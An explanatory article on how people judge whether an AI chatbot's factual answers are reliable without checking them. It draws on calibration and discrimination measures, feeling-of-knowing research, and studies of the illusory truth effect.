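# How users judge whether an AI system's answer is reliable without checking it

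## What is being judged, and how the judgement is scored

People often decide whether to believe an AI system's answer to a factual question without searching, opening a second source or working it out themselves. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in which English county King Henry I was born, reads "Yorkshire" and a line or two of background, and accepts the answer. It matches the answer key of a widely used trivia collection. But the same person could ask what colour the sun is when seen from space and accept "yellow" just as easily, although the correct answer is white. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) lists both questions among the material used to test AI models. The sun question comes from a set that pairs each correct answer with a popular misconception.

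In both cases the reader relies on a sense that the answer is correct. Psychologists have long studied that sense in people judging their own memories and solutions to problems, and researchers who study chatbot users have borrowed their concepts and scoring methods. The concepts need to be distinguished because someone reading an AI answer can be judging several things at once.

### Three judgements about one answer

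A reader using a chatbot can make three different judgements. "Do I know this?" is about the reader's own memory and doesn't depend on the chatbot. "Is the AI's answer right?" is about a particular response. "How well did the two of us do?" is about their joint performance, usually over a batch of work, such as a test taken with the chatbot's help. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a reader who knows nothing about Norman kings may still be right to believe the chatbot about Henry I, and may afterwards badly misjudge how many such questions they got right together.

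People give different ratings when asked separately about themselves and about the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with the help of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 on a five-point scale and their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.41. The gap was widest, 4.28 against 3.24, among people who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. One of the displays of uncertainty narrowed it to 4.09 against 3.52 by lowering people's confidence in themselves and raising their confidence in the AI. So the two judgements influence each other, but measuring one does not measure the other. The joint judgement can also vary separately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI help raised people's scores but also widened the gap between those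 scores and their self-assessments.

Judging how confident an AI seems is different from judging whether its answer is right, though the two are easy to confuse. An adviser can be very sure of something that the listener knows to be false. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments, with between 52 and 113 people in each, on how observers judge the confidence of others. In the basic version, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the agent had been. Observers thought a robot was more confident than a person, even though the same statistical rules generated the choices and response times of both. The effect also appeared with general knowledge questions, and it shrank when the task was to categorise emotions.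 In a further experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the agents' ability and traced the effect to those beliefs. Since people can attribute more confidence to a machine than to a human who behaves in exactly the same way, how sure an AI sounds is at best a cue to whether its answer is right, and a study has to record it separately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants give two separate ratings from 0 to 100, one for how likely it is that a partner picked the intended piece and one for how confident the partner sounds.

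### Monitoring, control and reliance

Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and thinking, which is called monitoring, and using those judgements to decide what to do next, which is called control. The Henry I reader is monitoring when they feel that Yorkshire sounds right, and exercising control when they close the chat without a search. A study can collect data on both. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also asks participants what they would do next (accept, undo, ask for an explanation or a check, or give a more specific instruction), so the researchers can see whether people act on their doubts.

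The habit of describing AI use in these terms goes back largely to 2024, when *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, by Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, compared the user of a text- or image-producing system to a manager who delegates work to a team. A manager has to know what they want, put it into instructions, assess the results, and decide whether the job was worth delegating. The paper sorts the demands on users into prompting, evaluating and relying on output, and "automation strategy", meaning deciding which tasks to give to the AI and how. Evaluation has become a larger share of the work, because people who used to write a text or a program now assess one. It is hard to do well because the output can be long, the ease of producing it may raise people's confidence, it can contain errors that a human would not make, and for something like an email there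 is no single correct answer to compare it with.

Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish a reader's confidence in the system from the reader's confidence in their own ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. They count only the second as metacognitive, though the two probably interact. They argue from existing research and report no experiment of their own. Much of the research they cite on reliance concerns older AI systems that classify or recommend. In one chess study, for example, players' confidence in themselves predicted how far they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that, at the time, no studies had measured and manipulated the self-confidence of generative AI users.

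After judging an AI answer, a user accepts or rejects it, and can make two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires. People can distrust a system and still rely on it because they have no alternative.

Researchers use these definitions in more than one sense. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten looked only at the final decision, as the definitions above do, and ten used a narrower scheme that also depends on what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. (The remaining two used a third scheme, about how far the technology dominates the user.) *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, also takes the narrower approach, counting overreliance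 only when people who had the right answer adopt a wrong one from the AI. If a reader already believed that Henry I was born in Kent and keeps that answer after the chatbot also says "Kent", this is overreliance under the broad definition but not under the narrower one, because the advice didn't change the reader's answer.

The narrower scheme separates people whom the AI led astray from people who would have been wrong anyway, but it requires each person to give their own answer first. In 20 of the 22 experiments, they did. The Henry I reader never gave one, and had no reason to. When people read and accept an answer without first giving their own, only the broad definition can be applied, although it does not distinguish misled readers from those who were already mistaken. Both definitions differ from a count of how often people agree with the AI. Someone who accepts every answer without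 judging any of them never underrelies, and will score well on accuracy if the system is good.

### Calibration and discrimination

To score the monitoring itself, a researcher asks for the probability that each answer in a series is correct, then compares these confidence ratings with the answer key. The researcher looks for two different things in the comparison.

Calibration is the match between average confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated person is 75% confident in each of many answers, about 75% of those answers should be right. Confidence above accuracy is overconfidence, and confidence below it is underconfidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, add that imperfect calibration is not always a mistake, because someone may have good reason to give every answer a low confidence rating if a confident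 error would have very serious consequences for them.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 70% to 80% and 80% to 90%. In each bin $B_m$ one takes the difference between the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the proportion of answers that were right, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and ignores the sign. Then one averages these differences, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

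$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination, which many papers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Its usual measure is the AUC (for "area under the curve", after the graph from which it was originally read). Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and call the number of pairs $P$. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher confidence, and $T$ the number of ties, which count half:

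$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{P}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three users rate ten chatbot answers, seven of which are right. User A gives every answer 70%. User B gives each right answer 95% and each wrong answer 90%. User C gives 90% to five answers, three of which are right, and 50% to the other five, four of which are right.

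| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 93.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE, bins 0.1 wide | 0 | 0.235 | 0.30 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. For User A all 21 are ties, so the AUC is 10.5 divided by 21, or 0.5. User A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. User B rates the right answer higher in all 21 pairs, although the margin is only five points and B's average confidence is 23.5 points too high. The size of the margin doesn't affect the AUC. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a starker example, of someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. User C shows why the ECE needs bins. C's average confidence looks perfect, but C is 30 points overconfident on half the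 answers and 30 points underconfident on the other half, and tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

The ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Steyvers and colleagues use bins 0.1 wide, which put both of User B's ratings, 90% and 95%, in the same bin. With 15 equal bins, another common choice, the two ratings land in different bins and B's ECE rises from 0.235 to 0.305, even though the ratings haven't changed.

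The AUC cannot be calculated for someone whose answers were all right or all wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. This is a practical problem with short tests. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) scored people's confidence in their own answers on a final test of six questions. It had to leave out 64 of the 146 participants in the group without AI for this reason, and the other 82 had an average AUC of 0.75. Someone with five right answers and one wrong has only five pairs, so an individual score from such a test is very rough. This problem will get worse in studies of chatbot users as chatbots improve, because a system that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers for users to detect.

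Servajean and Servajean object that AUC also depends on how good someone is at the underlying task. A person who can barely do the task has little information for telling their correct responses from their mistakes, so two groups with different AUCs may differ in skill rather than metacognition. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, but it assumes a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that it has no proper meaning for open-ended factual questions, which are the kind people mostly ask chatbots. AUC remains more practical for those questions, as long as one is wary of comparing values across easy and hard sets.

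### Which answers to check, and whether to check at all

Suppose each user has time to look up three of the ten answers, and that looking something up always gives the right answer. User B picks the three with the lowest ratings, finds all three errors and ends with ten right answers. User A has no basis for choosing, so A picks three at random, which on average finds 0.9 of an error and leaves 7.9 right answers. B does better despite being very overconfident, because the choice of what to check depends only on the order of the ratings.

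Calibration still matters. Suppose a missed error takes ten minutes to repair and a check takes two. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, which means whenever well-calibrated confidence is below 80%. User A, who is 70% confident in every answer, checks all ten and spends 20 minutes. User B, whose ratings never go below 90%, checks nothing, misses all three errors and loses 30 minutes. Checking only the three wrong answers would take six minutes, but it requires both B's ranking of the answers and A's sense of how often the system is right overall. A user also needs calibration to decide whether to rely on the system for this kind of question at all, which is the manager's problem of what to delegate.

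User B's fault is easier to repair than User A's. If User B learns that this chatbot gets only seven in ten of these questions right, B can start checking the answers at the bottom of the list. Knowing this doesn't help User A, who already knew it. Similarly, developers can often correct the calibration of an AI model's confidence after the fact by rescaling it. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state its confidence, with and without a step that matched the training targets to the observed accuracy. The step cut the ECE by 0.27 and barely changed the AUC.

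*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) provides experimental evidence that discrimination helps people choose. In the experiment, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common in a three-second animation of moving dots. They answered, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. For four of the groups, the AI was right 66% of the time and only the AUC of its confidence varied. People ended up 67% correct when the AUC was 0.5 and 78% correct when it was 0.99. A fifth group also reached 78%, with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. Participants were told the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. Chatbot users rarely get that kind of feedback. The discrimination was also the AI's, not the participants' own. Still, the result supports the arithmetic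 above. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) also treats discrimination as central to knowing when to take an AI's advice, and warns that high confidence ratings from an AI can raise people's trust even when the AI is inaccurate.

Cacioli found a related pattern in four AI models. The more informative a model's confidence was about its own correctness, the more accuracy it gained by declining to answer when its confidence was low. The models' overall accuracy did not predict this gain. Ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gained, but with only four models, that would happen by chance about one time in 24.

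Discrimination, or knowing which answers are doubtful, helps only people who can do something about the doubtful ones. Li and Steyvers use the mathematical model behind their experiment to show that someone who is guessing should always follow the AI, however good or bad its confidence signal, because they have nothing better to switch to. The same goes for a reader who would never look anything up.

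A respectable AUC can also come from telling easy types of question from hard ones or from telling right answers from wrong ones within a type, and the two call for different remedies. *System Switch* (2026) examines a fast decision model that picks commands in games and must determine when to switch to slower reasoning. The version whose confidence best separated right choices from wrong ones overall did so almost entirely by type of situation. Its confidence was high for fights, where 98% of its choices were right, and low for exits, where none were. Within a single type, its AUC was 0.52, about chance. A chatbot user could get a good score in the same way, by knowing that chatbots are reliable on capital cities and less reliable on obscure dates, yet be unable to spot the one wrong date in a list. That knowledge helps the user decide which topics to check, but catching the wrong date requires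 a cue that differs from one answer to the next.

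## Feelings of familiarity and of already knowing

Familiarity is one cue that does differ from answer to answer. If a reader once learned where Henry I was born, "Yorkshire" may feel familiar when "Kent" doesn't, and that feeling is evidence for the answer. But an answer can also feel familiar because the question contained well-known names, or because the reader saw the same claim an hour ago. Psychologists have studied such feelings since the 1960s, mostly with trivia questions and word lists, and have found that people are often bad at telling what caused them.

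### Producing an answer and recognising one

People can often recognise an answer when someone supplies it, even if they could not recall it from the question alone. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) asked 32 students general-knowledge questions, and the students recalled 41% of the answers. Each student then saw nine of the questions they had missed, with four possible answers to each. The students chose correctly 49% of the time, when blind guessing would have given 25%. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they must have known about 32% of the answers they had failed to recall.

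That estimate is rough, because someone can also find the right answer by ruling out the other three. Recognition is also not always easier than recall. People can sometimes recall a word they fail to recognise if the recall test gives them a better hint. According to *When is recall higher than recognition?*, this cannot happen when the hints are identical.

A chatbot turns the first task, recalling an answer, into the second, judging one. Someone who types "In which county was Henry I born?" will usually read "Yorkshire" before seriously trying to think of a county. If they had tried and failed to think of one, they would have realized that they didn't know. Now they only have to decide whether "Yorkshire" seems right, and it is much easier to say yes to that. A reference book has the same effect. Both also show only one answer, while the students' test showed four. A student who sees Yorkshire,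 Kent, Devon and Norfolk can notice that all four seem about equally plausible, but a chatbot user has to think of the alternatives unaided.

### Hart's method

Before the AI system's answer appears, the user may already feel that they know it, even if they can't recall it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the usual way of testing it, in two experiments with 22 and 16 participants. People first try to recall the answers to questions such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they can't recall, they judge whether they would recognise it. Then they take a multiple-choice test (Pluto, Venus, Earth or Jupiter), and the researcher compares their judgements with the results.

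Hart found the feeling fairly accurate, and later studies mostly agree that it beats chance by a moderate margin. Nelson and colleagues measured it with a statistic called gamma. Like the AUC, gamma is based on pairs, here an answer the person later recognised and one they didn't. It leaves out ties and subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order, so chance is zero. Their students averaged 0.29, so roughly 65% of the untied pairs were in the right order, which corresponds to an AUC of at most 0.65.

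Hart's explanation was that the mind contains a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when the attempt to retrieve it fails. This would save people from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists files without opening them. If people had such a monitor, the feeling "I know this one" would be a direct reading of memory, and a chatbot user could trust it as a check on the answer. People should also then be the best judges of their own memories. However, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that a person's feeling of knowing was a worse predictor of what that person would recognise than the number of other people who had recalled the answer.

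### Familiar questions

Most researchers have since given up the idea of a direct reading and think people infer what they know from other cues, including the question itself. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) asked people to decide very quickly whether they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. The more often people had met the parts of a problem, the more often they claimed to know its answer. For example, practice with 25 + 39 made them more likely to say they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, neither of which they had seen before. A later experiment by Reder's group showed the same effect when people had too little time to find an answer.

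Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested separately how the familiarity of a question and memory for its answer affect the feeling of knowing. Participants learned pairs of words and later had to supply the second word when they saw the first. They had already seen some of the first words in an unrelated task, where they rated how pleasant the words were. This earlier exposure raised their feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. Participants recalled more of the second words when they had generated them during learning instead of reading them, but their feeling of knowing did not change.

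### The amount that comes to mind

In Koriat's own account, the feeling comes from trying to retrieve the answer. Even a failed attempt brings back fragments, such as a first letter, a similar name or a vague memory of a classroom. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling. People have no direct way of telling whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

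To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. The students then named colours for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They reported as many letters as they could, rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognising the whole string, and tried to pick it out of eight. The average rating was 18 when they reported no letters, 40 when they reported two and 88 when they reported four. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had the higher average rating in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition was generally worse when students reported more wrong letters. Two students each once reported the entire string from the previous trial, getting all four letters wrong. Their ratings on those two trials averaged 90.

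According to Koriat, the feeling of knowing is right more often than not because most of what comes to mind is correct, even though the feeling itself doesn't depend on correctness. Of all the letters the students reported, 88.8% were correct, so simply counting letters predicted recognition about as well as the students' own ratings did (a gamma of 0.58 against 0.55). The feeling should therefore fail on questions that bring mostly wrong material to mind, and Koriat (1995) found questions where it did. When Israeli participants had to name the US state where Yale University is located, none gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% of them did. Another group had to locate the College of William and Mary. They could have run through the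 same list of states, but the name meant nothing to them, no state came to mind, and they correctly felt that they didn't know.

### What separates the two accounts

Much of the evidence fits either account. A familiar question tends to bring more to mind, so a researcher who makes a question more familiar may raise both cues at once. In one early experiment, people who had seen the names of other cities in a state felt surer of knowing its capital. The names may have made the state more familiar or given people more candidate answers. Schwartz and Metcalfe's result is also less decisive than it looks, because it counts against the idea that people sense whether the correct answer is retrievable, which Koriat never claimed.

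Each account is supported by a result that the other can't easily explain. The arithmetic problems produced a feeling of knowing before people had time to retrieve anything. The consonant strings all came with the same instruction to recall the target, so the question's familiarity couldn't have varied between trials, yet the feeling of knowing rose with each extra letter.

In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) varied familiarity and accessibility independently, using questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. The famous ballet makes the question familiar. The word "composer" brings many names to mind, whereas most people can think of very few choreographers.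 Having many candidates is a reason for doubt, because there are more ways to be wrong.

Forty students rated their chance of recognising each answer among four options. Their ratings averaged 49% for questions with a familiar subject and 33% for the others. They averaged 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones, so having more candidate answers made people more confident, mainly when the subject was familiar. The same pattern held in eight sets for which nobody had recalled any correct answers, so it can't have come from a hidden awareness of what was right.

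Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that familiarity first prompts people to search their memory, and that whatever they retrieve then adds to the feeling of knowing. They had less success showing that the two effects occur in this order. In a second experiment, some students had to respond as soon as they had read the question, which took them about two seconds. Category size affected even these early responses, which it should not have done if familiarity acts first.

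In the first experiment, students' confidence was 16 points higher on questions with a familiar subject, but their multiple-choice accuracy was only two points higher. They were right 28.6% of the time on those questions and 26.6% on the rest, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. However, Koriat and Levy-Sadot had deliberately chosen questions of similar difficulty. Outside the laboratory, people usually do know more about famous ballets than about obscure ones, so familiarity would be a better guide to what they know.

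### Ease mistaken for memory

A statement or an answer is easier to read the second time, so ease of reading is a reasonable sign that the reader has seen it before. But a sentence can also be easy to read for other reasons, such as clear print or a predictable ending. People notice the ease but not its source, and may attribute it to the wrong cause, which psychologists call misattribution.

Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why Do Strangers Feel Familiar, but Friends Don't?*, produced false memories this way with invented words. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe the experiment in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. Participants first read a list of real words, easily pronounced nonwords such as HENSION and WIMBER, and hard-to-pronounce ones such as STOFWUS. Later they saw a mix of old and new items. They read each one aloud, decided whether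 it was a real word, and then said whether it had been on the first list.

New nonwords like HENSION caused the most false memories, even though participants processed real words most easily. Ease alone therefore doesn't explain the feeling of having seen something before. Whittlesea and Williams attribute the result to participants' expectations. People expect to read real words easily, so the ease needs no explanation. Participants were surprised when a meaningless string read so smoothly, and they explained the surprise to themselves by supposing that they had seen the string earlier. In *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001), they report that the same idea accounts for feelings of familiarity with things other than language.

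Something similar happens when people retrieve an answer themselves. In 1993 the psychologists Kelley and Lindsay argued that people's confidence in an answer rests on how easily it comes to mind, so they can mistake ease of retrieval for knowledge. Consistent with this, students in Koriat's consonant-string study felt surer of knowing a string when they had begun their answer sooner, among trials with the same number of reported letters. But an answer may come to people quickly because they learned it thoroughly at school or because they happened to read it that morning.

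### "I knew that already"

People who have just read a fact may believe that they knew it all along. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024), in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, tested this in four experiments with 773 participants in total. Each participant read 25 trivia statements, then saw them again mixed with 25 new ones, and said whether they had known each one before the study (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?*).

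In the first experiment, every statement was true, for example that a koala's pouch opens rearward. Participants claimed prior knowledge more often for statements they had just read. In the second, every statement was false, for example that golf was originally called "mintonette", and the researchers asked participants whether they had already known it was false. They said yes slightly more often for the repeated statements. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, can't explain this second result, because believing that golf was called mintonette wouldn't lead someone to claim they had known it wasn't. Repetition seems to have given participants a sense of prior knowledge, which they applied to whatever they were asked about.

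The other two experiments repeated the procedure with the same true and false statements, but also asked anyone who claimed to have known a statement where they had come across it. They could choose a book, a newspaper, the radio, television, the internet or another person, or say that they hadn't known it after all. Very few withdrew their claim. So asking people for a source does little to correct the illusion, perhaps because it is easy to name a plausible one.

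People are better at separating old knowledge from new when asked what they just learned than when asked what they already knew. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) had nearly 1,000 people study factual statements and then take a general-knowledge test. People told to write down only the answers they would have recalled without studying wrote about 20% too many, while those told to write down only answers they had learned during the experiment wrote roughly the right number. Begg and colleagues conclude that people have part of the information they need to tell the difference, but that being asked what they already knew distracts them from it.

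### Reading a chatbot's answer

Suppose someone has heard of Yale but doesn't know which state it is in. They ask a chatbot, which wrongly answers "Massachusetts". (Current chatbots would be very unlikely to get this wrong, but the steps would be the same for a harder question.) The name "Yale" is familiar, so the person has some feeling of knowing the answer while still typing the question. One or two north-eastern states may come to mind and strengthen that feeling.

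Without the chatbot, the reader would now try to settle on one state and fail. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gives the struggle to bring something to mind as an example of the cues people use to monitor their uncertainty about facts. Because the chatbot replies before the reader has struggled to remember, the reader misses the best sign that they don't know.

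"Massachusetts" then appears in a short, clear sentence. It is a well-known name of the right kind, and perhaps one of the states that had already come to mind. The reader takes it in at once, and if they expected a harder question, the ease may mildly surprise them, as it did with HENSION. They feel that the answer fits, though "Connecticut" might have felt just as good if the system had given that instead. The feeling could have come from a real memory, the famous name in the question or the plain wording of the reply, and the reader can't tell which from the feeling alone.

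The reader may also remember the answer after forgetting the chat. If they see the same claim again a week later, they may well think they have always known it. This might happen even if they doubted the claim when they first read it. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* quotes Speckmann and Unkelbach's suggestion that people who distrust a statement because of its source can later forget the source, while the statement stays easy to process.

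All of this is inferred from related studies. Koriat's students judged letter strings, Whittlesea and Williams used single invented words, and Speckmann and Unkelbach used isolated trivia statements. Cash and colleagues did study chatbots, but they compared how well people and chatbots judge their own answers, not whether a chatbot's answer feels familiar to its reader. A direct test would have some users write down their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, then ask all users which answers they had known beforehand. If the account is right, users who only read should claim to have known more answers than the others could produce.

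Results from three experiments suggest that the account needs a limit. In *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, McLennan (2023) tested claims like the one in the Yale example, which is new but about a familiar topic. Participants might first read that the Nile flows northwards and later have to judge the false claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. They judged fully repeated claims true more often than new ones, but partly familiar claims no more often than new ones. One explanation is that a claim seems true when its parts are already connected in memory, and having just read about the Nile does not connect it with Asia.

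A familiar topic may thus make readers feel that they know the answer without making them believe whatever answer they are given. Wrong answers would then be more dangerous when readers have already met them as complete claims, as they have with popular misconceptions. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what colour the sun is when seen from space, and gets the wrong answer "yellow", has heard since childhood that the sun is yellow.

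## Repetition and ease of reading as signs of truth

A claim can seem truer to people who have come across it before, even if they have learned no new evidence for it. This is called the illusory truth effect. Most people who believe that the sun is yellow have come across that claim many times, but a single earlier encounter can be enough to produce the effect, even for trivia.

### The original experiment

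Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible statements on topics including politics, sport and the arts, and had them rate how sure they felt that each one was true or false. Few college students would have known the right answers. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two of them: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent. Participants gave their ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions, while others appeared only once.

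Ratings rose for repeated statements and stayed the same for the others. If participants had simply become more trusting as they got used to the task, ratings of the unrepeated statements would have risen too. The increase did not depend on whether a statement was true, so repetition made both the lithium claim and the capybara claim more believable and did not help participants tell which was true.

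Most later experiments have a simpler design. People first read or hear a list of statements, often while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. The estimate applies to statements people had met once before, because the researchers left out cases where people had met a statement several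 times before rating it.

In Hassan and Barber's data, participants rated new statements 3.76 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.67 between participants. An effect of 0.37 standard deviations would raise that average by about a quarter of a point, to 4.01. A shift of that size can sway an undecided reader but will seldom change a firm opinion.

Without a correction for missing studies, the estimate would have been higher, at 0.57 (*Supplementary Information*, Ye, Attali and colleagues). Small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates the average of the published ones, and Ye and colleagues found signs of this.

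Missing data are a further problem. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because too many papers left out the figures needed to calculate an effect. They catalogued 181 studies instead. All came from Western universities, and most tested trivia repeated word for word within a single session. Ye and colleagues also found data missing and had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. Their result ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the method of estimation. There is little doubt that the effect exists, but its size is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

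The effect also varied a good deal between studies. These are some of the estimates that Ye and colleagues give for particular conditions:

| Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
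| Repeated in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| People did an unrelated task at first | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People judged the truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |

Studies differ in several ways at once, and these figures do not adjust for that. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for it, the effect did not differ statistically significantly between true and false statements or between same and different wording. The effect was still weaker for headlines and much weaker when people had initially judged whether the statements were true.

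They offer two explanations for the headline results. Researchers may have taken less care to avoid ambiguity when choosing headlines than when choosing trivia, or readers may be warier of text that looks like a social media post. A chatbot's answer to a factual question looks more like the trivia. Repetition can also affect belief in claims that are not obscure, since Hassan and Barber cite work in which it raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew.

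### What further repetitions add

In two experiments, Hassan and Barber found that people believed a statement more the more often they had seen it, but each extra showing added less than the one before. In one experiment, 51 people rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, each shown one, three, five, seven or nine times. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones. The old statements had an average truth rating of 4.49, compared with 3.76 for the new ones. The other experiment showed some statements 27 times.

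Hassan and Barber had predicted a logarithmic curve. If $n$ is the number of earlier showings, it has the form

$$\text{truth rating} = a + b\,\log(n+1)$$

where $a$ is the rating of a new statement and $b$ is the strength of the effect. On such a curve, going from no earlier showing to one adds as much as going from one to three, from three to seven, or from 13 to 27. Someone who reads a claim for the second time has already received the largest single increase.

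Repetition can also make readers doubt a claim if they notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who took a newspaper interview with the founder of the microcredit system and inserted the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers feel that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Of all these experiments, this one most resembles a long chatbot answer that states its main claim at the start and repeats it in a closing summary.

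### Ease without repetition

The usual explanation of the effect is processing fluency, the ease people feel when reading or understanding something. People have learned that statements that are easy to understand are often true, so they treat the ease that comes with repetition as a sign of truth. If this is correct, a statement that is easy to read for some other reason should seem truer even the first time people see it.

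Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing the colour of the print. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clear ones more often. The colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, and the effect did not depend on repetition. It was small, with a standardised difference of 0.13, about a third of the meta-analytic estimate for repetition.

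Rhyme has a similar effect. In 2000 the psychologists McGlone and Tofighbakhsh gave people unfamiliar rhyming sayings, either in their original form or reworded to keep the meaning but lose the rhyme. People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be a more accurate description of human behaviour than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's meaning from how poetic it was. Hassan and Barber mention that people also rated statements as truer when the speech was easier to understand.

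A statement can also be easy to process because its parts fit together. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey", which is false because the Andean condor is larger. Many readers know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are large, so the parts of the statement support one another. "The California Sparrow Hawk is the world's largest bird of prey" has the same form, but people don't generally associate sparrows or sparrow hawks with great size. According to the referential theory, repetition works by strengthening such links in memory. A chatbot's wrong answer that Yale is in Massachusetts resembles the condor example.

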